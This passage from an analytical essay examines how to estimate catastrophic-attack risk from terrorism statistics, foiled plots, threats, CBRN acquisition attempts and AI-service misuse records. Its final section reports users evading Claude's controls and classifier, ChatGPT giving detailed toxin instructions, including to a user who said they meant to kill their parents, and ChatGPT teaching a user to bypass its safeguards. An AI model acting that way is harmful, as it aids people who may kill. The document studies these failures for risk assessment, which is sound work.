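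Reich and Porter compare the problem to forecasting extreme rain in the southern United States. Tropical storms produce most of the extremes there, so measuring more of the ordinary thunderstorms that produce most of the data may reveal little about the worst floods. They doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to September 11. A higher threshold removes more of the irrelevant cases, but it leaves so few attacks that the shape of the curve is highly uncertain.

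The raw counts mostly fit the power law. With an exponent of 2.4, it predicts about 100 attacks with more than 50 deaths and 40 with more than 100. The actual numbers, excluding September 11, were 102 and 33. The shortfall in attacks with more than 100 deaths could be chance or the start of a steeper decline. Mohler (2013), in another of the comments, found a similar bend in the data on bombings. Allowing the curve to steepen above 80 deaths cut the estimated chance of a September 11-sized bombing from 37 percent to about 4 percent. However, Mohler chose the 80-death threshold by eye, only 43 bombings exceeded it, and the improvement in fit was not significant by the usual standard.

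The published intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested Clauset and Woodard's method on simulated data. In two of six set-ups, the 90 percent intervals contained the right answer only 64 and 71 percent of the time.

In their *Rejoinder* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defended the power law because a simple curve is less likely to overfit a handful of extreme events, and because it was the only candidate with a published mechanism. In one such mechanism, from the 2007 paper, longer planning multiplies the number of people an attack could kill but also gives the authorities more time to stop the plot. If 38 percent of plots survive each doubling of the potential death toll, attack sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4. The overfitting argument is good, but the mechanism is weaker support because Clauset and colleagues describe it as a toy model and did not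 measure how quickly plots grow or fail.

*Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) reports that the Hamas-led attack on Israel, the deadliest attack of 2023, killed over 1,100 people. Reich and Porter's central estimate for the highest threshold implies that only about 1 in 200,000 attacks with more than 100 deaths would be that large, while the power law implies about 1 in 29. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the older database counts each target in each city as a separate attack, and the gunmen struck many places that day. Reich and Porter's interval also allows for a heavier tail than their central estimate. Even so, it is hard to believe a curve that makes both this attack and September 11 practically impossible.

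These curves describe only attacks that happened. Gill (2013) points out that the data omit attacks that terrorists cancelled and plots that governments thwarted and kept quiet. The estimates therefore assume that prevention will keep working about as well as it has so far.

### Near-collisions on the road

Road engineers use extreme value theory to estimate crash rates from near-collisions. A common measure is time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Several seconds is routine, half a second is alarming, and zero is a crash. Two cars pass through the small values before they collide, so an engineer can record many close encounters, fit a curve to the closest ones, and extend it to zero.

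*The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (Songchitruksa and Tarko, 2006) used near misses to estimate the rate of right-angle collisions at 12 intersections with traffic lights. At seven of them, the estimate fell within the range that past crash records supported. The estimates were imprecise because the observation period was only eight hours, but a simulation suggested that three to six weeks of observation would be about as informative as four years of crash counts.

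In a more recent test, *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds and compared the results with police records for 2021 to 2023. They used one model of driver behaviour trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. When they fitted a curve to the near-collisions in each simulated hour and averaged the results, all five estimates fell within the 95 percent intervals from the crash records. When they pooled the hours before fitting the curve, three did. None of the estimates from a traditional model based on fixed driving rules fell within the intervals, but the researchers had not adjusted that model to the Leeds intersections.

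Scoring five out of five is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because each intersection had only one to eight crashes in three years, which made the intervals wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every intersection would also have scored five out of five. However, the method gave its highest estimate to the most dangerous intersection, which a uniform guess could not have singled out.

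Counting the crashes in the same simulation did not give a usable estimate. At the most dangerous intersection, which had fewer than three real crashes a year, the simulated rate was 47,304 a year. Liu and colleagues think this happened because the model had learned from many near-collisions but hardly any crashes. A model can therefore produce realistic near misses without correctly simulating how they turn into crashes. The extreme value curve did better because it needed only the near-collisions and a measure of how close each one came to a crash.

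The choice of scale matters even in road safety. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) found that the performance of two standard methods depended on how closeness to a crash was measured. But engineers can identify a bad measure by checking it against actual crashes, and they can repeat the check at other intersections.

### A common scale for bombs and pandemics

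Deaths do not provide a similar scale for attacks. People can count them after a stabbing or a pandemic, but the count measures how much harm an attack did, not how close it came to doing more. For example, a bombing that kills ten people is not an early stage of a pandemic. Weapons-related queries, purchases and failed production runs usually kill nobody, so death tolls leave them out.

Extending a curve from small events to large ones makes sense if the same process produces both. This is similar to Hale's condition for accidents, that ratios make sense only within one scenario. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) gives the example of earthquakes, whose sizes follow a power law and whose physical causes are fundamentally the same at every size. A bomb kills only people near it, but a contagious pathogen can keep spreading from each victim to others, so its death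 toll depends on factors with no equivalent in a bombing, such as how easily it spreads and how soon people isolate.

Natural epidemics have a much heavier tail than terrorist attacks. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) analysed 72 epidemics, the largest of which killed 138 million people. A power law with an exponent of about 1.34, converted to the form used here, fitted those with at least 33,100 deaths. A log-normal curve also fitted the epidemics. Under the power law, 45 percent of epidemics that kill 100,000 people go on to kill a million, whereas on the terrorism curve only 4 percent of attacks reach ten times any given death toll. The terrorism curve is therefore wrong for a pandemic weapon. The epidemic curve may not be right either, because the record consists of natural diseases that had already become large outbreaks, and an engineered one might die out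 early or be worse than any of them.

The other half of the objection is that a new technology can change the tail of the distribution without changing the rest of the data. Suppose a new tool lets 1 in 10,000 severe attacks kill a million people. The expected number of these catastrophes among 994 severe attacks is about 0.1, so there is a 90 percent chance that the record will contain none. An analyst who fits a power law with an exponent of 2.4 to that record will estimate the risk of a million deaths at about a thousandth of its true value. More data on ordinary attacks would make the estimate of the exponent more precise but would not correct this error.

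Forecasts from past data can be wrong even without a new technology. White (2013) points out that someone making such a forecast in 1864 would have expected no American president to be assassinated in the next 40 years, but three were killed by 1901.

Fitted curves can also overestimate the largest attacks. Under a power law with an exponent of 2.4, the largest of 994 severe attacks has a 5 percent chance of killing more than about 12,000 people. Mohler asks whether an attack with knives or guns could kill that many. If not, the power law must fail above some death toll, and data on smaller attacks don't show where.

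Defenders of the statistical approach can point out that attacks with very different weapons follow similar patterns. Clauset and colleagues fitted separate power laws to total casualties (deaths plus injuries) for each weapon type and found exponents of 2.37 for firearms, 2.52 for explosives, 2.6 for knives and 1.9 for fire. This similarity would be hard to predict from how the weapons work, and it is a fair answer to the objection that every kind of attack is too peculiar for statistics.

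The reply holds only for the general shape, though. On those exponents, a tenfold increase in casualties leaves 13 percent as many fires but only 2.5 percent as many knife attacks, so an analyst needs data on each weapon to find its exponent. Unlike a pandemic, none of these weapons spreads from one victim to the next. Clauset and colleagues warned that the right policies might break the patterns they had found, and a new kind of weapon could do the same.

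They fitted a curve to chemical and biological attacks, but they had only 19 cases. The largest was the sarin attack in Tokyo, and they considered its recorded total of 5,012 casualties too high. The fitted exponent was 1.5, with a standard error of 0.2. Taken literally, this gives each such attack a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a million casualties. That chance becomes 1 in 63 if the exponent is one standard error lower, or 1 in 16,000 if it is one standard error higher. More cases would narrow this range, but we would still learn little about a contagious weapon from more toxin attacks.

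## Foiled plots, threats and attempts to acquire weapons

Analysts can separately count the failed plots that severity curves leave out. In the United States, these plots outnumber attacks.

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examines 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009 whose planners meant to kill people or destroy critical infrastructure. The authorities foiled 68 of them. The other 18 went ahead, including the failed attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson, 2017) summarises 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017. It was published by START, the University of Maryland consortium that also maintains Binder's database. Only 15 of these plots succeeded completely, and in 82 percent of cases somebody foiled at least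 part of the plan.

Both studies suggest that about four plots in five fail because someone intervenes, but this ratio depends on what the police are trying to stop. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, such as arson at new housing developments. Police usually give these attacks low priority and had foiled none of them. Adding them to the 86 plots would cut the foiled share from 79 percent to about 31 percent.

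Police effort also affects how the number of recorded plots changes over time. In the Maryland database, the yearly number of plots that stopped short of an attack rose fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005 and then dropped sharply. Binder thinks the later surges and declines match periods of tougher enforcement. The Islamic State's chemical attacks increased in the 2010s and then collapsed, and the number of foiled and abandoned plots followed the same pattern one to two years later. Someone who relied on the plots as a warning would have seen the danger late, and could have kept seeing it after the attacks had begun to fall.

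### How plots come to light

Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, argues that agencies usually stop terrorist plots because they get precise information about a specific plan, most often from domestic police and security work, and that the popular picture of a brilliant analyst connecting scattered clues is mostly wrong.

Of the 68 foiled plots in Strom and colleagues' data, 29 came to light through a report of the plot itself. In 12 of these, a member of the public told the authorities, and in another 12 the plotters tried to recruit someone who turned out to be an informant or undercover agent. Only two came to light because a plotter threatened the target. Links to known terrorists or earlier terrorist activity exposed 17 plots, investigations of other crimes exposed 12, and reports of suspicious behaviour exposed 10. The researchers acknowledge that public sources probably understate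 the role of secret intelligence.

No foiled plot in the study first came to light through a report of stockpiled weapons or suspicious materials. Police often found such things later, once they had another reason to search. This weakens the case for using purchases as an early signal, although it may be less true of biological weapons. A supplier of dangerous pathogens has far fewer customers than a shop that sells guns or fuel, and might notice an odd one. The study included only seven plots with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, too few to tell whether they differ in this way.

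Foiled plots also differ from the ones that go ahead. In the same study, nearly 30 percent of plots by a single person reached execution, compared with 16 percent of plots by groups. START found a larger gap for "lone wolves", who had no direct outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with fellow plotters. They accounted for 14 percent of plots, but 63 percent of the confirmed or possible lone wolves had some success, compared with 21 percent of plots overall. Bombings were more common among the foiled plots, and armed assaults were more common among the successful ones.

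Police probably foil more plots by groups with bombs than by lone gunmen because conspirators can inform on each other and a bomb-maker often needs supplies or advice, whereas a gunman may need neither. An analyst who studied only foiled plots would therefore worry too much about groups with bombs and too little about individuals with guns. The pattern is partly reassuring about catastrophic weapons, because police have many chances to notice a team that needs scientists, equipment and months of work, but it is not reassuring about someone who already has the skills and materials.

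Strom and colleagues also looked for missed warnings in the 18 plots that went ahead. They found them in seven, and found no reference to an earlier clue in the other 11. In four of the seven, nobody fully pursued the clue, and in the other three the attacker was already under investigation or court supervision. Even a good clue may have an innocent explanation. Before an army officer shot people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, the FBI had screened his emails to a radical cleric and decided they were for a research paper.

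### Undercover stings

Informants and undercover officers sometimes take part in plots as well as detecting them. In 114 of their cases, START's researchers could tell when the authorities discovered the plot. In 61 of these, the authorities discovered it at the earliest stage, when someone communicated an intention to attack. The table shows how far those 61 plots then progressed.

| Furthest stage reached | Plots |
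|---|---|
| Communicating an intention | 13 |
| Trying to acquire weapons or other means | 21 |
| Practice and training | 1 |
| Settling on a target and method | 14 |
| Carrying out the attack | 12 |

The authorities knew about all of these plots early but let many of them continue, probably to gather enough evidence to prosecute. In most of the 12 that reached the final stage, undercover officers supplied fake weapons and waited for the suspect to collect them or try to set them off.

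Because a fake bomb can't explode, the danger in these 12 plots depended on what each suspect would have done without the officer. Ranking plots by how far they progressed would still put these at the top, and each counts as a near miss under the stricter definition from industrial safety, since it was one event short of an attack.

Even in a well-documented case, it is hard to establish whether a plotter would have obtained a weapon without a sting. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) describes Demetrius Van Crocker, a Tennessee man who in 2004 tried to get explosives and sarin, a nerve agent, from an undercover FBI agent. Crocker also said he had made mustard agent, but there is no evidence that he had. His intent was clear, but the sting could not show whether he would have found a real supplier.

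According to *American Jihadi Terrorism*, human rights and civil liberties groups have suggested that people who plan attacks with informants may be essentially different from real terrorists. If so, some sting plots would not have existed without the police. But not every sting should be counted as harmless, because some suspects might have found a real accomplice if the police had left them alone.

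The number of stings police run can greatly affect the count of foiled plots. Suppose 100 people in a country talk about carrying out an attack, and 5 of them would eventually do it. If the police have enough informants to run stings on 10 of the 100, chosen at random, they will record 10 foiled plots and prevent half an attack on average. With four times as many informants, they will record 40 foiled plots and prevent two attacks on average. A newspaper could then report that terrorist plots had quadrupled, even though the expected number of attacks still to come had fallen from 4.5 to 3.

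### People who threaten and people who prepare

Direct threats rarely preceded attacks on prominent public figures in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The US Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project examined all 83 people known to have attacked such a figure, or come close to it, in that period. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) reports that none of the 43 who went through with an attack had directly threatened the target beforehand. Of all 83, fewer than a tenth had made a direct threat to the target or to the police.

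Meloy and Amman (2016), in *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015*, found much the same in a later period. They identified 58 attackers from news reports. For 39 of them, they could tell whether the attacker had made a direct threat, and only two had. Even if the other 19 had all made direct threats, that would be 36 percent of the attackers.

Researchers at the Secret Service distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) write, "Some persons who pose threats never make threats." A person poses a threat by moving towards an attack, for instance by choosing a target, getting a weapon or studying the security arrangements. This distinction is close to the one between a statement and a precursor attempt.

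Investigators who use this approach look at what a person has been doing, not at whether he resembles past attackers. Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues explain in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts* that attacks are so rare that almost everyone who fits a profile is harmless. A profile can also miss an actual attacker. In 1975, the most widely accepted profile of a presidential assassin was a slightly built, unemployed man aged 20 to 40, born abroad. That September, Sara Jane Moore, a stocky American accountant in her mid-forties, shot at President Ford.

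Attackers rarely warn their targets, but they often tell someone else. Two-thirds of the people in the Secret Service study had said or written something to family, friends or colleagues, or in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack. Researchers call this leakage, and CNA (2024), an American research organisation, describes it as a core warning behaviour in the literature on public violence. Many foiled terrorist plots also came to light because a plotter talked about them. But the Secret Service studied only attackers and people who came close to attacking, so its figures cannot show how many others say similar things and do nothing.

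Threats may still be a useful signal. Fein and Vossekuil point out that the studies leave out people who made a threat and might have attacked if the police hadn't stopped them. The share of attackers who made a threat is also different from the chance that someone who makes a threat will attack.

Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 2,000 threaten a public figure each year. Every four years there are 20 attacks, and one of the 20 attackers made a threat first. In an average year, 1 in 8,000 people who make threats attacks, compared with about 1 in 21 million other adults. People who make threats are therefore more than 2,000 times as likely to attack, and the police are right to investigate them. But 95 percent of attacks come from people who made no threat, so we could infer very little about the number of attacks from the yearly number of threats.

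### Attempts to acquire unconventional weapons

The Maryland database grew out of an earlier one, Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) by Non-State Actors, or POICN. Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced POICN in *Pick Your POICN*, with 517 events between 1990 and 2017. *Breaking taboos* reports that 224 of these involved the use of a weapon.

*A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) sorts the events in an early version of the dataset by the furthest stage each reached. The lowest stage covers everything from a group discussing a weapon to a failed attempt to acquire one. The middle stage is possession without use, and the highest is an attack. For the United States between 1990 and 2013, the paper lists 35 events at the lowest stage, 6 at the middle stage and 47 attacks.

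This pattern is the opposite of a pyramid. Since an attacker must obtain a weapon before using it, these counts would mean that 53 of 88 plots, or 60 percent, acquired an agent, and that 89 percent of those went on to use it. The true rates are almost certainly much lower, because journalists report poisonings but nobody reports it when two people discuss one and drop the idea.

An analyst who used those rates elsewhere could greatly overestimate the number of attacks. Suppose the authorities had missed nine out of ten American plots that went nowhere. There would then have been 350 such plots instead of the recorded 35, and 47 attacks out of 403 plots is a rate of 12 percent, not 53 percent. The error cancels out if the analyst multiplies the 53 percent by the number of recorded plots, but not if the analyst applies it to a more complete source, such as an AI company's records of people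 discussing weapons.

The share of events that end in an attack also varies widely between movements. Binder lists 22 events linked to anti-abortion extremists, all of them attacks, and 22 linked to the far right, only 2 of which were attacks. One explanation is that using an irritant chemical may require so little preparation that police have hardly any plot to discover, while more ambitious plans give them time to act.

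Chemical weapons are the most common type in every version of the database. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, count 400 events involving chemical agents, 107 biological, 55 radiological and 18 nuclear, with some events in more than one category. Binder's more recent percentages imply that about half of the chemical events led to an attack or attempted attack, compared with about a fifth of the biological ones. Part of this gap may come from plotters who considered both kinds of weapon and then used a chemical one, since 51 events involved interest in both.

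Countries differ in how much they disclose. The database lists 24 events in China, but 22 of them are from 1998, when the government reported a series of events by one group. The United States has the most events, partly because its courts publish so much. The geographic distribution of recorded events therefore also reflects where courts are open and journalists are active.

The database also leaves out most crimes without an ideological motive, some of which are deadlier than terrorism. Binder's team has begun a separate list of criminal cases, most of them from 2014 to 2023. It has only 71 events, but they caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. In the team's records of individuals, 12 people acting alone killed five or more victims each, 203 in total. Only one of the 12 is known to have had an advanced education. All of them had criminal motives, so monitoring extremist groups would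 not have identified them.

For radiological and nuclear weapons, analysts can also count missing material. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects government reports of theft, loss and trafficking in its Incident and Trafficking Database. Participation is voluntary, and many entries concern equipment that owners lost or threw away, so a rise in entries may reflect better reporting or more carelessness. Such losses are only loosely related to terrorism. Ackerman and Jacome cite close to 400 cases between 1990 and 2010 in which high-threat radiological material fell out of regulatory control, and write that such incidents have since doubled. Yet they know of only one incident since 2012 in which a violent group or individual pursued or used a radiological weapon.

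### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is an unusually useful case because it failed repeatedly with biological weapons before it succeeded with chemical ones. According to Ackerman and Jacome, the cult experimented with anthrax, botulinum toxin, cholera, Q fever and Ebola between 1990 and 1995. They attribute its failure to strains that did not cause disease and crude delivery methods.

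The cult tried several times to release biological agents in and around Tokyo, but outsiders saw almost nothing. In the summer of 1993, people living near one of its buildings in the city complained about a terrible smell. Investigators established only years later that the cult had been trying to spread anthrax from the roof. A database of biological attacks compiled at the end of 1993 would have contained none of these attempts. Anyone using it might reasonably have concluded that nobody in Japan was interested in such weapons, although a rich and determined group had been trying to use them for three years.

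On 27 June 1994, cult members released sarin in Matsumoto, near the lodgings of judges hearing a case against the cult. Seven people died soon afterwards, and hundreds more were hurt. Police identified the poison within days but suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and kept chemicals at home. The analyst's count would have risen from zero to one, probably with a note describing the attack as a strange local crime.

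In July, villagers near the cult's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes, and police later found traces in the soil that pointed to sarin. A national newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. Police were preparing to raid the cult's buildings when its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing 12 people and injuring more than 1,000.

Simply counting events would have been little help at any point. By the beginning of 1995 there had been one chemical attack, a few complaints about smells and a soil sample, which is fewer events than an ordinary year of hoaxes might produce. Weighting the events as nuclear regulators do would have given a very different result. At Matsumoto, somebody had obtained a nerve agent, released it and escaped, so most of the barriers to a larger attack had already failed, and the soil sample then suggested who was responsible.

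The weighting would have required judgement, because a statistician who relied on past attacks would have had no comparable case. Bale and Ackerman, citing the weapons researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, write that Aum was the first non-state group to use an actual chemical warfare agent, although others had used toxic chemicals.

Even if the authorities had known about the biological failures, they might have drawn the wrong conclusion. The failures were good evidence that the cult could not make an effective biological weapon, but much weaker evidence that it could not kill many people, because its leaders could try another method. A separate count for each type of weapon would have shown the biological attempts failing but missed the cult's switch to chemical weapons.

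### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. The letters killed five people and infected 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

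If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he needed to take almost none of the steps that monitoring systems are designed to detect. He already worked with anthrax, so he did not have to buy it, steal it from someone else or ask anyone how to handle it. Investigators later pointed to the unusual hours he had spent alone in the laboratory before the letters were sent, but scientists work late for many reasons. He also did not belong to a violent group that an informant could have joined.

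Nobody recognized the first batch of letters as an attack until the attack was well under way, so it did not serve as a warning of the second batch, which the sender posted about three weeks later. Doctors did not diagnose the first case until early October, only days before the second batch, and officials initially thought that the victim might have caught the disease naturally.

The two cases would have misled an analyst in different ways. Aum made many precursor attempts, but outsiders missed or misread most of them. There may have been hardly any before the letters. Better reporting between police forces, health officials and suppliers would help with a group like Aum, but catching an insider would require controls inside the laboratory, such as a rule that nobody works alone with dangerous pathogens.

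### What failed attempts reveal

Optimists read the long record of failed plots as evidence that the barriers work. The Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* notes that Aum had a practically unlimited budget but still couldn't buy a significant capability on the black market, so its own scientists had to spend years developing a chemical weapon. Ackerman and Jacome add that biological weapons are difficult to obtain, produce and deliver, and that there is no evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack by a non-state group with a contagious agent.

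Pessimists see the same list as evidence that some people persistently want these weapons and lack only the skill. Aum kept trying for five years despite repeated failure. If the skill became easier to obtain, perhaps with help from an AI model, the next group with similar intentions might succeed. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, take a middle position. They warn the authorities not to exaggerate the threat, but argue that the potential for a true mass-casualty attack will persist and might grow.

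Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about the future. Both can accept that an attempt has had a low chance of success so far. Optimists expect that chance to stay low because the obstacles are numerous and hard to remove, while pessimists think most of the obstacles result from a single shortage that technology could end.

The reasons past plots failed could help to estimate how much danger a new technology would add. Suppose 20 plots failed because the plotters could not produce the weapon. Nobody knows how well the later barriers would have worked, and if a new tool removed the production barrier, all 20 plots could proceed to an attempted release. Now suppose that four plots failed at each of five different stages. Removing one barrier would let only four plots continue, and they would still face any later barriers. Both cases have 20 failed plots, but the new tool would add much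 more danger in the first.

What we can learn from a failed attempt also depends on who made it. Binder notes that the people in the Maryland database generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Their failures show that amateurs find these weapons difficult, but are weak evidence about experts. Aum is better evidence for the optimists, because its biological programme failed despite having money, time and trained scientists. That suggests that general scientific education is not enough, and that advice from an AI model might not be enough either.

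But Aum is also some of the best evidence against complacency. It failed with five biological agents but killed people with a chemical one about four years after it began. The anthrax letters are further evidence, since a specialist apparently had no trouble with the stage at which Aum's scientists had failed. The letters killed few people compared with a catastrophe, but an envelope is a poor way to spread a disease, and it is unclear whether the sender wanted to kill more.

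The optimists therefore have the stronger case about the present risk from amateurs, but the pessimists do about what could happen if expertise spread. A fall in failed attempts would not settle the argument, because it could mean either that fewer people were trying or that more were getting further without being caught.

Researchers could learn more by recording why each plot failed. Binder suggests that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. The necessary details are often missing. The Maryland team does not know the education level of 393 of the 541 people in its records. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* found that searches and surveillance often stopped plots, but in other cases the reason was unknown. Court files and interviews with convicted plotters could fill some of these gaps,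 although the interviews would be expensive and raise ethical problems.

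## Weapons-related queries and banned accounts on AI services

An AI company may see a plot while the plotter is still asking questions, whereas court files and interviews describe it after it has ended. Some of what these companies see became public in 2026, mostly through Anthropic's September report, a newspaper investigation of ChatGPT, and a letter that OpenAI wrote after a mass shooting in Canada. The figures in these sources measure different things, and none measures how many people were trying to cause a catastrophe.

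### Anthropic's biological cases

Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. As far as the company knew, nobody in the industry had published such evidence before. The users bypassed controls that keep people in certain countries from using Claude. The table shows what each project involved and how it was handled by Anthropic's biological classifier, the software that screens conversations for dangerous content.

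| Research | Claude's contribution | Effect of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Edited write-ups of the research | Blocked the original request, for help with a grant application, but not the later editing |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
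| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | None, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| An atlas of venom toxins, intended for finding medicines | Helped build the atlas and a system for optimising toxins | Almost none |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and the progress reports | Almost none |

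Anthropic traces only the first case to a blocked request, so a count of blocked requests would have missed most of this activity. The classifier did not block the two toxin projects because Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were experts working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. A count of bans for biological misuse could also have missed these projects, because Anthropic banned the accounts for evading its regional restrictions.

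Context was sometimes a more useful clue than the content of a request. Anthropic investigated the first project partly because the application described civilian research to be done at a military institute. Without that detail, the request could have come from a vaccine laboratory.

Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, so the cases are at most precursors, not precursor attempts. Even a complete record of the conversations might not show whether they did. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Researchers who believed this would have had no malicious purpose to reveal to a chatbot.

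It is also hard to tell how much danger the AI model added. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. The research group probably already had physical access to the viruses. The danger in this case depended much more on what the laboratory could do without Claude than on how heavily the researcher used it. Anthropic treats the five cases as evidence that state-linked institutions are using its models for dual-use research, not as a sign that an attack is near.

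Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes a social media user who complained that nobody can verify Anthropic's claims. The complaint is fair, although Anthropic had a good reason to withhold names, because naming scientists who may have done nothing wrong could put them at risk. The company also has commercial interests, and was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). The cases are still useful as examples of what can happen, because they include details that embarrass the company, such as its own model writing the entire smallpox-family application.

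### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

McPhillips describes all of these efforts as involving potentially concerning activity, but Anthropic uses that phrase in the previous sentence, for the kind of activity its five case studies illustrate. If "most" means that at least 18 of the 35 were not of concern, then at most 17 were, and the true number could be three or four. A reader of the CNN article could therefore overestimate the number of concerning efforts by a factor of two to ten.

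Multiplying 35 by 12 would not give a yearly total either, because research projects last longer than a month and monthly sweeps would count the same ones repeatedly. Suppose five projects begin each month and each lasts six months. A 30-day sweep would find the five that began during the month and about 30 that were already running, or about 35 in total. Multiplying by 12 would give 420, although only 60 projects would begin each year.

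The sweep began with a set of institutions, so it could find only people connected to them. It would not have found a group like Aum Shinrikyo or an insider at an American laboratory.

### The Wall Street Journal's investigation of ChatGPT

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI said most of the queries concerned poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers lethally accurate. ChatGPT had explained some of the material simply enough for a high-school student to follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

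OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also told the Journal that it refers such queries to the police when it considers the danger credible. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that the law did not require OpenAI to report them.

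The period the number covers is unclear. Pearl writes that OpenAI detected these users "last summer", meaning the summer of 2025, while The Decoder writes that they had been asking since then. A few hundred users in one summer would be about four times the rate of a few hundred in a year.

These answered queries are more worrying than the ones a model refuses, because a barrier failed. How much this matters depends on which barriers remained. With a simple poison, the user's own hesitation may be almost the only one left, but someone seeking a contagious weapon would still have to obtain materials, produce the agent and release it, and an accurate text may not help much with that practical work. The experts reviewed ChatGPT's answers but did not assess whether the people who read them could have used them. The Decoder describes it as an open question whether chatbots create new risks or only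 make existing information easier to find.

The number of answered queries depends on company policy as well as on users. According to The Decoder, OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. If a company relaxes its refusals, more dangerous questions will get answers even if people ask the same ones as before. The increase in answers could raise the risk, but it would not mean that more people wanted weapons.

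Kim (2026), in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, recounts a case from the Journal's investigation in which a user asked ChatGPT in early 2026 how to make a banned toxin and said it was for killing their parents. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions. The parents may have been in real danger, but nothing about the request suggests an attempt at mass murder.

Anthropic argues that open malicious intent is often evidence that a person is not very sophisticated, because capable actors know that companies are watching and present their work as ordinary science. Counting only people who state a harmful purpose would therefore mostly pick up those least able to cause a catastrophe, but counting everyone who asks about advanced virology would mostly pick up scientists.

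The argument assumes that the user has to supply the skill. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic finds that people no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated hacking, because AI models can do so much of the work. If models became as useful for producing biological weapons, a novice who announced a plan could be as dangerous as an expert who hid one. Stated intent would then be a much more important signal than it is today.

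### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The clearest public example of an AI service banning a user who later carried out an attack is a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then killed six people at a local secondary school before killing herself. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

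OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the account holder had broken the rules and whether to contact the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI's rule at the time required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in The Sun Malaysia).

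Requiring a threat to be imminent works poorly for early warning. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may well have been right that no attack was imminent in June. But precursors are useful partly because they leave time to act, and this rule excluded the cases that left the most time.

OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police by the time O'Leary wrote, because a person planning violence may not discuss the target, the means and the timing with a chatbot. She wrote that the company would refer the same account if it discovered the account now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not done so. British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient", DW reports. The province later sued the company in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming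 Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

The decision about whether to call the police was not the only mistake, because the ban also failed to keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found her second account only after the police had released her name. In September, an American journalist who had obtained some of the conversations reported that ChatGPT had taught the user how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

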